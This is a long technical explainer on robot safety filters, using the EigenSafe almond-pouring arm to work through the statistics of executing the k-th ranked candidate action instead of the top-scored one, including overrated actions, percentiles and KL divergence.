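# Choosing the k-th ranked action instead of the top-scored one in safety filtering

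## How a filter picks one action from many candidates

A safety filter checks, replaces or selects a robot's actions before the robot executes them. Some filters draw many candidate actions from a trained model at every time step, score each one for safety and execute one of them. The highest-scoring candidate may still be a bad action, because the score is a learned estimate and a large overestimate can rank a bad action first. A simple remedy is to execute the k-th ranked candidate instead, for some fixed k.

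The direct evidence for choosing the k-th ranked action comes from one robot experiment in *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026). A UR3, a small robot arm with a two-finger gripper, has to pick up a bowl of almonds, carry it to a pan on a toy stove and pour. Spilling almonds outside the pan or hitting anything on the way counts as a safety failure.

### The policy that proposes the actions

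A policy is a trained model that proposes actions for the current situation, called the state. For the almond arm, the state consists of two camera images plus readings of the arm's position and the gripper. The action is the next command to the arm.

The policy learns by behaviour cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the model until it reproduces the recorded command for a recorded situation, so nobody has to write instructions for how to hold a bowl. *VITA* (2025) describes this as ordinary supervised learning of a mapping from observations to actions.

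Nobody has written down what to avoid, either. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai point out in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) that a cloned policy may not learn to act safely in risky situations if the demonstrations contain none. Mistakes also compound, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains: after one slip the robot may be in a situation that few demonstrations cover, and there it is more prone to slip again. For example, if the gripper closes a little too low on the rim, the arm may have to lift from a grip that hardly any demonstrations show.

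People also do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrations grasp the left rim of the bowl and half the right. A model that can output only one action may average the two, which puts the gripper in the almonds at the middle of the bowl. A stochastic policy avoids this by learning a distribution of actions, so it can sample many actions for the same state. Jang and colleagues use flow matching, which transforms random noise into an action. Each run starts from new noise, so running the model fifty times on the same camera images yields fifty candidate actions.

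Those proposals can differ a lot in quality, which gives a filter better and worse actions to choose between. The almond policy learned from both successful and failed demonstrations, so it can propose actions that spill the almonds as well as actions that pour them correctly.

### What the safety score measures

The safety score is a learned estimate of how safe an action is in the current state. The model that produces it is the scorer, which some papers call a critic or a verifier. A useful score has to account for what happens later, since lifting a bowl with a poor grip spills nothing at first. Jang and colleagues plot the score over one run of the unfiltered almond policy, and it drops when the arm has a precarious grasp, before the spill.

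Their score has a definite meaning. Write $s$ for the state, $u$ for the action and $\psi(s,u)$ for the score. Suppose the robot executes $u$ now and afterwards behaves as it did in the recorded demonstrations. For large $t$, the probability that it gets through $t$ time steps without a failure is then approximately

$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ steps} \mid s,u) \approx c\,\psi(s,u)\,\gamma^{t}.$$

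Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly the chance of staying safe decays for the system as a whole, and $c$ is a constant. Neither depends on the action, so both cancel when we compare two actions in the same state. An action with a score of 0.8 makes the robot about twice as likely to stay safe over a long run as an action with a score of 0.4.

This holds for the exact function, but the robot has only a neural network's approximation of it, fitted to the recorded trajectories. Even the exact function is a relative measure. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of safety, and the formula does not set a value below which an action counts as unsafe. Many filters need such a value, so this affects the choice of filter.

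### Three ways to filter

In control engineering the term "safety filter" usually carries stricter requirements. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, assemble one from a fallback policy that can keep the system inside a safe set of states, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a scheme for overriding the proposal when the monitor flags it. If the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter rejects every proposal that fails the check, the system stays safe from then on. (The guarantee assumes that the monitor and the fallback are themselves sound, which is hard to establish for learned ones.)

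In the simplest design, the robot executes the policy's proposed action as long as the safety score stays high enough, and switches to a backup policy otherwise. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) require a backup policy to bring the system from nearby states into a known safe region within a set time, without passing through danger, and then keep it there. For the almond arm, the backup policy might stop the arm, level the bowl and lower it to the table.

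Switching has known drawbacks. If the policy keeps pushing toward the edge of the safe set, the filter keeps interrupting it, which Wang and colleagues warn can cause erratic motion. Kim and colleagues say that such filters often test whether the backup manoeuvre would work rather than whether the policy's own course is safe, so they may break off a pour that would have gone fine. Jang and colleagues object that switching has no principled way to balance safety against completing the task. For example, an arm that puts the bowl down whenever safety is uncertain will spill few almonds but may also pour few into the pan.

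A gentler design replaces a rejected proposal with the nearest action that passes. In Tabbara and colleagues' version, the robot executes the policy's proposal if its score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the filter samples alternatives, some from a second policy trained for safety and some by adding random noise to the proposal, and executes the passing alternative closest to the proposal. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches step by step for the closest safe action and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. With such a filter, the almond arm might keep its planned path but lift more slowly.

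In the third design, which *EigenSafe* uses for the almonds, the policy supplies a pool of n candidate actions instead of a single proposal, and the filter selects one by score. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes DreamAvoid, which also evaluates several candidates before acting. It samples short action sequences from a robot policy and predicts the consequences of each, but it intervenes only during a critical phase of the task.

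Nearest-action filters and selection by rank are easy to confuse because both can score a whole batch of candidates, but they use the scores differently. A nearest-action filter keeps the candidates that pass a threshold, then picks the one closest to the original proposal. If the threshold is 0.6, a candidate scoring 0.95 has no advantage over one scoring 0.61. Selection by rank has no original proposal and chooses only by the order of the scores.

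### Algorithm 1, step by step

Jang and colleagues give their selection rule as Algorithm 1 in their paper. It needs a trained stochastic policy, a trained scorer, and two whole numbers the engineer fixes in advance: the pool size n and the rank k. Rank 1 is the highest score in the pool and rank n is the lowest. At each time step, the robot does the following.

1. It observes the current state $s_t$.
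2. It draws n candidate actions $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(n)}$ from the policy, all for that same state.
3. It computes a score $v^{(i)} = \psi(s_t, u^{(i)})$ for every candidate.
4. It sorts the candidates by score and takes the one with the k-th largest value.
5. It executes that action.

At the next time step the robot is in a new state, so it draws a new pool and repeats the same steps. The almond experiment used pools of 50.

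The filter only affects which of the policy's proposed actions reaches the arm. It doesn't change the policy's weights, the internal numbers set by training, so one can add it to a finished policy without retraining, which is a large part of its appeal. With n = 1, the filter has only one candidate to choose from, so the robot runs the unfiltered policy.

The same property means the filter cannot produce an action that the policy did not propose. If all fifty candidates would tip the bowl, the robot executes one of them, because Algorithm 1 has no backup policy and no threshold at which it would stop. The paper's conclusion slightly overstates the filter's safety when it says the filter executes "only those deemed safe". The algorithm executes a candidate that scores well *compared with the rest of the pool*, even if every candidate is unsafe. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues describe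 does not apply to this algorithm.

On the other hand, a rank suits this score. Since $\psi$ compares actions and has no natural cutoff, an engineer who wanted a threshold would have to find one by trial. A rank depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change if one doubles them all or compresses them into a narrower range.

### A pool of five

Suppose the gripper has just reached the bowl, and the policy proposes n = 5 candidate actions. The motions and scores below are made up.

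| Rank k | Candidate action | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twist the wrist sharply while lifting | 0.93 |
| 2 | Lift slowly from a centred grip | 0.78 |
| 3 | Lift slowly from a slightly off-centre grip | 0.71 |
| 4 | Lift fast from a slightly off-centre grip | 0.42 |
| 5 | Lift before the gripper has fully closed | 0.18 |

With k = 1, the arm executes the sharp twist. With k = 2, it lifts slowly from a centred grip, as a careful person probably would. With k = 5, it starts to lift with the gripper half open. If the scores carry any information, setting k = n is worse than having no filter, because the robot then executes the worst-rated proposal every time. Running the policy unfiltered is equivalent to picking from the pool at random, which would sometimes select the better candidates.

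The other two designs would handle the same situation differently. Suppose the policy had proposed only the fast lift, which scored 0.42, and the threshold was 0.6. A switching filter would hand control to the backup policy, which would return the bowl to the table. A nearest-action filter choosing among these five candidates would probably execute the slow lift from the off-centre grip, since that is the passing candidate most similar to the fast lift.

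An action's rank also depends on which other actions the policy proposes. If the policy had not proposed the twist, the centred lift would have moved up to rank 1, and a filter with k = 2 would have executed the off-centre lift at 0.71, even though neither lift had changed.

The twist has the best score, and there may be nothing wrong with it. Executing the candidate with k = 1 is called top-score selection, or best-of-N (N is the pool size n), and it would be the safest choice if the scorer were always right. Jang and colleagues avoid it because, they write, it raises the risk of out-of-distribution actions. These are unlike the actions in the training data for that state, so their scores have little evidence behind them. Perhaps no demonstrator ever twisted the wrist with a full bowl in the gripper. The 0.93 would then be an extrapolation from quite different movements, and the twist might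 be an overrated action, one whose score is much higher than its true safety warrants.

The filter cannot distinguish an overrated twist from an excellent one, because both score 0.93. With k = 2, it always skips the top candidate. This protects the almonds if the score was wrong, but if the score was right, the arm performs a 0.78 action instead of a 0.93 one. The best k has to be found by trial, and Jang and colleagues found that a rank of about n/5 worked best in the one task they tested. Their explanation for avoiding k = 1 is plausible, but they do not report how far the top-ranked actions were from the training data.

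## Why the top-scored action may be badly overrated

Whether the sharp twist deserves its 0.93 depends on how Jang and colleagues trained the scorer and on what their recorded robot runs contain.

### How EigenSafe learns its score

Recall that the chance of getting through $t$ steps without a failure is approximately $c\,\psi(s,u)\,\gamma^{t}$. To survive $t+1$ steps, the robot has to survive the first step and then $t$ more, starting from the next state $s'$ with the next action $u'$. So the chance of surviving $t+1$ steps is the average chance of surviving $t$ steps from wherever the first step leads. If we write both chances with the formula and cancel $c\,\gamma^{t}$, we get a rule that the exact score obeys:

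$$\gamma\,\psi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s',u')\big], \qquad \text{with } \psi = 0 \text{ after a failure.}$$

An action's score times $\gamma$ equals the average score one step later. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.98, and a hurried lift leads half the time to a spill, which scores 0, and half the time to a secure carry, which scores 0.8. The average score one step later is 0.4, so the lift should score 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41. Mathematicians call such a $\psi$ an eigenfunction and $\gamma$ its eigenvalue, which is where the name EigenSafe comes from.

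An untrained neural network breaks this rule almost everywhere. Training adjusts the network and $\gamma$ together to reduce a loss that measures the violation:

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{W_{\text{eig}}}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,u,s',u')\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s'\text{ safe}]\,\psi(s',u') - \gamma\,\psi(s,u)\Big)^2 + W_n\Big(\max_{(s,u)\in\mathcal{D}}\psi(s,u) - 1\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded steps that begin in a safe state, $\mathbf{1}[s'\text{ safe}]$ is 1 if the next state is safe and 0 if it is a failure, and the two $W$s are weights, both set to 1 for the almonds. The sum penalises each recorded step where the score times $\gamma$ differs from the score one step later. The term with the maximum pushes the largest recorded score to 1, because otherwise a network that output 0 everywhere would satisfy the rule. The rule's other unwanted solutions are negative somewhere,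 which a survival probability can't be, so an extra penalty on negative scores steers training away from them.

Every state and action in this loss comes from the recordings, including $u'$, which is the action the robot took next. The cloned policy is not used. Many reinforcement learning methods instead train a value estimate by searching for the next action with the highest estimated value. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) describes how this search can select actions far outside the training data, where the estimates have large errors. In one of its experiments, a simulated robot earned negative returns while its value estimates were huge, and more data did not fix the mismatch. EigenSafe's scorer avoids this search during training, but the filter performs it later when it ranks fifty new candidates and, with k = 1, executes the one with the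 largest estimate.

The loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of unrecorded actions. Even the push towards a maximum of 1 applies only to recorded pairs, so the loss doesn't prevent a strange action from scoring 1.3.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their method depends on recorded failures, and they write that it may have trouble distinguishing safe regions from regions with little data, especially when it learns from a fixed dataset, as the almond scorer does. Failures lower scores, but recordings without any twists contain no spills from twisting, whether or not twisting is safe.

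An experiment with a different filter shows that this coverage can matter on a real arm. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot lift an open bag of candies. They trained one safety scorer only on the actions of a cautious safety policy, and another on a mixture that included actions aimed at the task. With the cautious-only scorer, the filter permitted erratic movements and the robot spilled candies in 20 per cent of trials, more often than with the mixed-data scorer. The almond scorer avoids this mismatch because it was trained on the same recordings as the policy whose actions it ranks.

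### How a cloned policy can propose unfamiliar actions

Every candidate comes from a policy trained to imitate the recordings in that shared dataset, so it seems that no candidate should be out of distribution.

But the recordings contain few examples of some situations. The almond dataset has 353 runs, and the camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so there are a limited number of similar moments to learn from for any one state. Demonstrators also made some movements only once or twice. The policy can reproduce these rare movements even though the scorer was trained on too few examples to score them reliably.

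A large pool is also more likely to contain rare movements. Suppose the policy proposes an odd lift once in 100 samples. Without the filter, the robot executes that lift 1 per cent of the time, but a pool of 50 contains it at least once about 40 per cent of the time. If the scorer overrates the lift and ranks it first, a filter with k = 1 selects it every time it appears in the pool.

A generative policy can also produce actions that no demonstrator took. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a simplified arcade claw game, where it looks at a picture of some toys and picks a point to grab. The policy was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce an action. It reproduced the separate clusters of good grabs but also put a few points outside them. Pearce and colleagues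 note that a person generating images can throw out the failures, but nobody screens a robot's actions this way as it runs.

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) traces such failures to samples that fall between neighbouring clusters of training data, where there may be no data. These failures become rarer as the training set grows. In the almond bowl example, a sample could occasionally fall between the left-rim and right-rim grasps, so sampling may not entirely remove the averaging problem.

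Flow matching, which the almond policy uses, probably has the same weakness. It moves a single connected cloud of noise smoothly into the shape of the data, and a smooth transformation can't split one cloud into two without leaving a thin bridge of samples between them. Jang and colleagues do not report how often their policy produces actions that fall in such a bridge.

Finally, the filter can steer the robot into unfamiliar states. Pearce and colleagues warn that one bad action may be enough, and a series of individually ordinary actions may do it too. Suppose the filter picks one of the slowest lifts at every time step. Demonstrators lifted slowly at some moments and faster at others, so after a hundred slow choices the arm may be in a position that no demonstration reached. The policy is then extrapolating too, and every action in the pool may be unfamiliar.

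Nakamura and colleagues saw something similar with the bag of candies. Their filter searched for the nearest action that passed a safety check, and from one starting position it occasionally pushed the policy out of its training distribution. No candies spilled in those trials, but the robot completed fewer lifts than it otherwise might have.

This drift also means that $\psi$ no longer measures quite what it should. The formula assumes that after the current action the robot will behave as it did in the recordings, but the filter will apply to its later actions too. Even a perfectly fitted score would therefore reflect somewhat different behavior from that of the filtered robot.

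### When the top-scored action is still the best choice

Unfamiliar candidates and imperfect scores do not by themselves justify skipping rank 1. To see why, write each candidate's score as its true safety plus an error:

$$v = q + e.$$

Suppose true safety $q$ follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) across the policy's proposals, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$. Suppose the error $e$ also follows a bell curve, centred on zero, independent of $q$ and with the same standard deviation $\sigma_e$ for every candidate. Then the expected true safety of a candidate with score $v$ is

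$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid v] = m + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(v-m).$$

Because the fraction lies between 0 and 1, a high score overstates how safe a candidate is, but a higher score still means higher expected safety. This holds however large $\sigma_e$ is, as long as it is the same for every candidate, so the top-scored action remains the best choice in expectation.

For example, suppose the mean is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1. In a pool of 50, the top candidate scores about 0.82 on average, but its true safety averages about 0.66. The tenth-ranked candidate scores about 0.62, and its true safety averages about 0.56. An unfiltered robot averages 0.50. With errors like these, an engineer who chose k = 10 over k = 1 would lose about 0.10 of true safety for no benefit.

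The gap between 0.82 and 0.66 is an example of the optimizer's curse, the upward bias in the estimated value of the selected option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the concept in 2006, and separates estimating the winner's value from picking the winner. An engineer who quoted 0.82 as the arm's safety would overstate it, but switching to another candidate would make the arm less safe.

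### When skipping it pays

A very high score can come from a very safe action or from a very large error. The more common large errors are, the more likely it is that an error explains the score.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes top-score selection as the pool of candidates grows without limit, assuming true quality is bounded above and below. If the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top-scored candidate's quality approaches the best possible. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often, its quality levels off somewhere above average. With still heavier tails, an extreme score eventually indicates only an extreme error, and the top-scored candidate becomes no better than one picked at random.

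These results describe what happens as the pool grows without limit, and a pool of fifty may be far from that. In simulations with pools of up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that quality peaked and then fell as the pool grew when errors had the heaviest tails. They saw no decline within that range for milder tails that should eventually cause one.

Errors that vary in size between candidates are probably a bigger concern for the almond arm, since the scorer has much more evidence about some movements than others. Gui and colleagues show that even bell-curve errors can make top-score selection worse than random choice if the errors are most variable among the worst candidates. In one simulated failure the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a scorer can order candidates well overall and still be badly wrong at the top. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) similarly prove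 in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that when estimates are unbiased but differ in noise, picking the largest can be arbitrarily bad compared with the optimal rule.

In a made-up example, a familiar lift has a true safety of 0.70, and the scorer's error for it has a standard deviation of 0.05, while an unfamiliar twist has a true safety of 0.40 and an error standard deviation of 0.30. The lift scores above 0.85 about 0.13 per cent of the time and the twist about 6.7 per cent, or about fifty times as often. Even if the policy proposes ten lifts for every twist, a candidate that scores above 0.85 is about five times as likely to be a twist as a lift.

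The scorer in this example underrates twists as often as it overrates them, but the overrated ones rise to rank 1, while the underrated ones fall to the bottom of the ranking, where they do no harm.

Skipping the top-scored action helps only if scoring errors are larger, or heavier-tailed, among the actions that reach the top. Several studies suggest this happens in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes it in language models, where choosing from a larger pool leads to selecting atypical responses that the scorer rates inaccurately. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in simulated robot tasks where a larger pool raised the chosen action's predicted reward but lowered its true reward.

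The out-of-distribution explanation that Jang and colleagues give fits this model, but they do not report their scorer's errors at different ranks.

### An illustration with fifty candidates

The effect of rank is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose each of 50 candidates has the same probability $p$ of being overrated, independently of the others, and overrated candidates always take the top ranks. The candidate at rank k is then overrated exactly when the pool contains at least k overrated candidates, which has probability

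$$\sum_{j=k}^{50}\binom{50}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{50-j}.$$

The table gives the chance that the executed action is an overrated one, for three invented values of $p$.

| Executed action | p = 0.001 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (random candidate) | 0.1% | 4% | 25% |
| k = 1 | 4.9% | 87% | almost 100% |
| k = 2 | 0.12% | 60% | almost 100% |
| k = 5 | almost 0% | 4.9% | 99.8% |
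| k = 10 | almost 0% | 0.0025% | 84% |

At $p = 0.04$, the pool contains two overrated candidates on average. The scorer scores 96 per cent of the policy's proposals properly, yet top-score selection executes an overrated action in 87 per cent of steps. Choosing rank 5 reduces this to about 5 per cent, close to the unfiltered robot's rate, and choosing rank 10 reduces it to about one in 40,000 steps.

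At $p = 0.001$, the top pick is overrated in only 4.9 per cent of steps, but the risk accumulates because a robot acts many times in one task. Over 100 steps with independent pools, a robot using a filter with k = 1 has a 99 per cent chance of executing at least one overrated action, compared with about 10 per cent for an unfiltered robot. When overrated actions are this rare, taking rank 2 lowers the filtered figure to about 11 per cent, and taking rank 3 lowers it to about 0.2 per cent.

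Choosing the tenth-ranked action no longer protects the robot at $p = 0.25$. The pool holds 12 or 13 overrated candidates on average, and the tenth-ranked action is overrated 84 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the action an unfiltered robot takes. The filter would have to go down to rank 16 to do better than no filter.

The illustration overstates the risk at low values of k, because real overrated candidates would mix with good ones near the top, and some overrated actions are still safe, just less safe than they look. But it understates the risk at rank 10 by assuming that $p$ never changes. Suppose $p$ is zero in 84 per cent of states and 0.25 in the other 16 per cent, perhaps because the arm has drifted somewhere that no demonstration reached. The average is still 0.04, but rank 10 now executes an overrated action in about 13 per cent of steps, instead of once in 40,000.

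## What changes when the k-th ranked action is taken

The chance of executing an overrated action depended on an invented rate $p$, but counting is enough to show how k changes the choice of action, provided the n candidates are independent draws from the policy and no two have the same score. The almond policy's draws are independent because every run of the flow-matching model starts from new noise. Ties are unlikely if scores vary continuously, although a scorer that gave many bad actions exactly 0 would produce some.

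### Where the chosen action falls among the policy's proposals

Raw scores are hard to compare between states because a score of 0.7 may be mediocre while the arm reaches for the bowl and the best available once it has a bad grip. Percentiles avoid this problem by ranking an action only against others in the same state. An action's percentile is the share of all the proposals the policy could make in that state that would score lower. A random proposal is equally likely to land at any percentile, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

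For the k-th ranked candidate to sit at percentile $x$, one candidate has to land at $x$, k − 1 have to land above it and n − k below it. Any given candidate lands above with probability $1-x$ and below with probability $x$. Multiplying these together, and counting the ways to assign n candidates to the three groups, gives the probability density of the chosen action's percentile:

$$f(x) = \frac{n!}{(n-k)!\,(k-1)!}\;x^{\,n-k}\,(1-x)^{k-1}.$$

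The k-th highest of n independent, uniformly random points between 0 and 1 follows the Beta(n−k+1, k) distribution. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) states this textbook result with ranks counted from the bottom. The mean is (n+1−k)/(n+1), because the n points divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and k of those gaps lie above the k-th highest point.

The table below gives the means for a pool of 50. Its right-hand column shows the average score of the chosen action, in standard deviations from the policy's mean, assuming the policy's scores follow a bell curve.

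| Rank k | Mean percentile | Mean score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | +2.25 |
| 10 | 80% | +0.87 |
| 25 | 51% | +0.02 |
| 40 | 22% | −0.80 |
| 50 | 2% | −2.25 |

The chosen action varies little around these means. With k = 10, it falls between the 70th and 90th percentiles in about 94 per cent of steps, and below the policy's median in about three steps in a million. A middling rank therefore avoids the bottom of the distribution nearly as reliably as the very top.

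The ratio k/n roughly determines the mean percentile of the chosen actions, and the pool size determines how tightly they cluster around it. The best of five and the tenth of fifty have the same ratio and similar mean percentiles (83 per cent for the best of five). But the standard deviation is 14 percentage points for the best of five and 5.5 for the tenth of fifty. With the best of five, the filter still executes an action from the policy's top 1 per cent in about 5 per cent of steps, which practically never happens with the tenth of fifty.

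A large gap in percentiles may also mean only a negligible difference in safety. If all fifty candidates are nearly the same lift, so are the ones at the 98th and 80th percentiles. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports something like this for a robot policy that also predicts the outcomes of its actions. Fresh samples from the policy offered little to select from, and the worthwhile improvement came from proposals that departed from the policy's own action.

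### How far the filter departs from the policy

Top-score selection from a pool of 50 executes an action from the policy's top 1 per cent in 39 per cent of steps, just as a pool of 50 contained the one-in-100 lift about 40 per cent of the time. With k = 10, this happens only if at least ten of the 50 actions are in the top 1 per cent, which occurs in about one in 14 billion pools. An unfiltered robot executes such an action in 1 per cent of steps, so on this measure rank 10 is more conservative than no filter.

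At percentile $x$, the filter executes an action $f(x)$ times as often as the unfiltered policy would, so the density is also a multiplier. It peaks at 50 for k = 1, at the top of the distribution, and at about 7.3 for k = 10, near the 82nd percentile. If the scorer badly overrates a rare movement, the filter can make that movement up to 50 times as common with k = 1, but at most about 7.3 times with k = 10, whatever its score.

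The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses all the multipliers into a single number, the average of $\ln f(x)$ over the actions the filter executes, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if the filter changes nothing. At n = 50, it is 2.93 nats for k = 1, where the formula is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and 1.50 nats for k = 10. For comparison, a filter that picked at random from a fixed fraction of the policy's actions and never executed the rest would have to keep about 5 per cent of them to reach 2.93 nats, and about 22 per cent to reach 1.50.

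None of these figures depends on the shape of the score distribution. *Information properties of order statistics and spacings* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi, 2004) proves this for the KL divergence of any rank. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the formula for k = 1 and shows that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible actions is finite, since scores then don't vary continuously.

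However, KL divergence from the policy does not distinguish a filter that picks higher-scoring actions from one that picks lower-scoring actions. It is 2.93 nats at k = 50, the worst possible rank, just as it is at k = 1. *Information Properties of Generalized Order Statistics and Renyie Information* (Salmasi and Yari, 2015) shows that the divergence is smallest in the middle of the ranking. Even at k = 25 it is 1.25 nats, because the unfiltered policy sometimes proposes very high- and very low-scoring actions, and a filter fixed on rank 25 rarely executes either. Only a random choice from the whole pool reproduces the policy exactly, which is why *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one as its control condition.

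Staying close to the policy does not make an action safe either. The almond policy also learned from failed demonstrations, so some of its most typical movements may spill almonds. *DiVeR* (2026) raises this objection to TACO, a selection method that prefers candidates resembling the training data. TACO never uses the outcomes of the training recordings, so it cannot distinguish familiar actions that reliably fail from familiar ones that succeed. Staying closer to the policy helps only by limiting how often the filter executes actions that the scorer may have misjudged.

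### The price when the score is accurate

If the scorer is right, taking the tenth-ranked action instead of the top one reduces safety. With normally distributed scores, the chosen action's average score falls from 2.25 to 0.87 standard deviations above the policy's mean, so the filter loses about 60 per cent of the possible improvement.

Suppose the scores in some state are exact, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-ranked action then scores about 0.72 on average, and the 10th-ranked action about 0.59. Since ratios of EigenSafe scores are ratios of long-run survival chances, the robot is about 23 per cent more likely to stay safe if it takes the top-ranked action instead of the 10th. This difference comes from a single choice, and the robot makes a choice at every time step.

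Rank 10 of 50 is also an inefficient way to stay close to the policy if KL divergence is the only concern. Taking the top-scored action from a pool of only 11 gives almost the same KL divergence, 1.49 nats, and its average choice is 1.59 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.87. But it executes an action from the top 1 per cent in about 10 per cent of steps. An engineer who uses rank 10 of 50 gives up the extra safety to avoid the extreme top of the distribution, which is worthwhile only if the top is where the scorer goes wrong.

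### Why a safer action may not finish the task

The safety score does not measure whether the arm pours the almonds, so an arm that only hovers over the bowl is recorded as perfectly safe.

With $\gamma$ = 0.98, EigenSafe scores a pause that leaves the state unchanged about 2 per cent above the average for the demonstrators' actions in that state. This follows from its rule that an action's score times $\gamma$ equals the average score one step later. Because the state is unchanged, the later average equals the current one, so the pause scores the current average divided by $\gamma$.

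In a tense moment, if the candidates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pause scores 0.51, around the 54th percentile, and a good lift easily outscores it. In a calm stretch, the candidates may average 0.90 with a standard deviation of only 0.005. A pause then scores about 0.918, while the best of fifty ordinary movements scores about 0.911. With k = 1, the filter would execute a pause whenever the pool contains one. If 4 per cent of the policy's proposals are pauses, 87 per cent of fifty-candidate pools contain at least one, and the arm would move in only 13 per cent of steps. It would still reach its goal eventually, but very slowly. With k = 10, the filter would almost always skip the pauses, unless the demonstrators paused so often that pauses filled the first ten ranks.

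This could happen even with a perfect scorer, because the score for a pause doesn't account for the filter choosing another pause at the next step.

A robot can also make a safe move that leaves it no safe way to finish the task. For example, it might set the bowl down securely behind the stove, out of reach. Algorithm 1 uses only the safety score, while *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) checks candidates separately for predicted safety and for whether the task remains feasible. Those checks rely on imperfect predictions, so an action that leads to a dead end can still be eligible.

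It therefore helps to split the success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{safe}) \times P(\text{task completed} \mid \text{safe}).$$

Moving k towards 1 should raise $P(\text{safe})$ as long as the scores are accurate. The success rate also rises if spilling is the main obstacle to finishing, because a spill ends the run. But if the highest-ranked actions also stall, success can fall while safety improves. In a made-up example, a robot with k = 40 stays safe in 40 per cent of runs and finishes 90 per cent of those, for a success rate of 36 per cent. With k = 10 it stays safe in 85 per cent of runs and still finishes 90 per cent of those, so success rises to about 77 per cent. With k = 1 it stays safe in 95 per cent of runs but finishes only half of those, so success drops to about 48 per cent.

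Stalling could thus also explain a poor result at k = 1, even if the scorer overrates no actions. The safety rate distinguishes the two explanations, because success falls in both cases but safety falls only if the scorer overrates dangerous actions.

### How wrong the predicted gain can be

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that plan by searching for the actions a learned reward model rates highest. Lemma 1 in the paper bounds how far such a search can be misled. The lemma uses only scores and their errors, so it also applies to a safety filter.

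The lemma compares a selection rule with a reference, such as a random choice from the pool. The predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ is the average score under the selection rule minus the average score under the reference. The true gain $\Delta$ is the same difference in true safety, measured on the scorer's scale. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scoring errors across the reference, and let $w$ be the factor by which the rule makes each action more or less likely than the reference does. Then

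$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\text{average of } (w-1)^2 \text{ over the reference}}.$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gap $\hat\Delta - \Delta$ is the average of $(w-1)$ times the error (measured from its mean), and the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. An error shared by all the candidates does not affect their order, and it drops out when the mean is subtracted. Bakshi and Bose present the lemma as a tighter version of a bound for language models from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). The lemma's bound cannot be tightened without knowing more than the size of the errors, since a scorer that overrates each action in proportion to $w-1$ reaches it exactly.

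#### Within one pool

Suppose the policy has already drawn a single pool of 50 candidates, and the reference is a random choice from that pool. A filter with a fixed rank puts all its weight on one candidate, so $w$ is 50 for that candidate and 0 for the other 49. This gives $s = \sqrt{n-1} = 7$ for every k, because $s$ does not depend on which candidate received the weight.

A random choice among the top ten makes each of them five times as likely as before and excludes the other forty. Then

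$$s = \sqrt{\frac{10\,(5-1)^2 + 40\,(0-1)^2}{50}} = 2.$$

For a given pool, then, moving from rank 1 to rank 10 doesn't limit the possible damage. It also weakens the guarantee, because the predicted gain is smaller and the allowance for error is the same. A larger pool doesn't help either. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected top score is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, by a standard bound that Yu and colleagues use, while $s$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Bakshi and Bose conclude that the guaranteed gain for the top-scored plan eventually falls without limit as the number of samples grows.

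#### Averaged over pools

If the reference is instead the policy itself, before the pool is drawn, the factor $w$ is the multiplier $f(x)$. Averaging $(f(x)-1)^2$ over all percentiles and taking the square root gives $s$ of about 4.9 for k = 1 and about 2.0 for k = 10. Mroueh's formula for k = 1, $s^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, gives the same 4.9.

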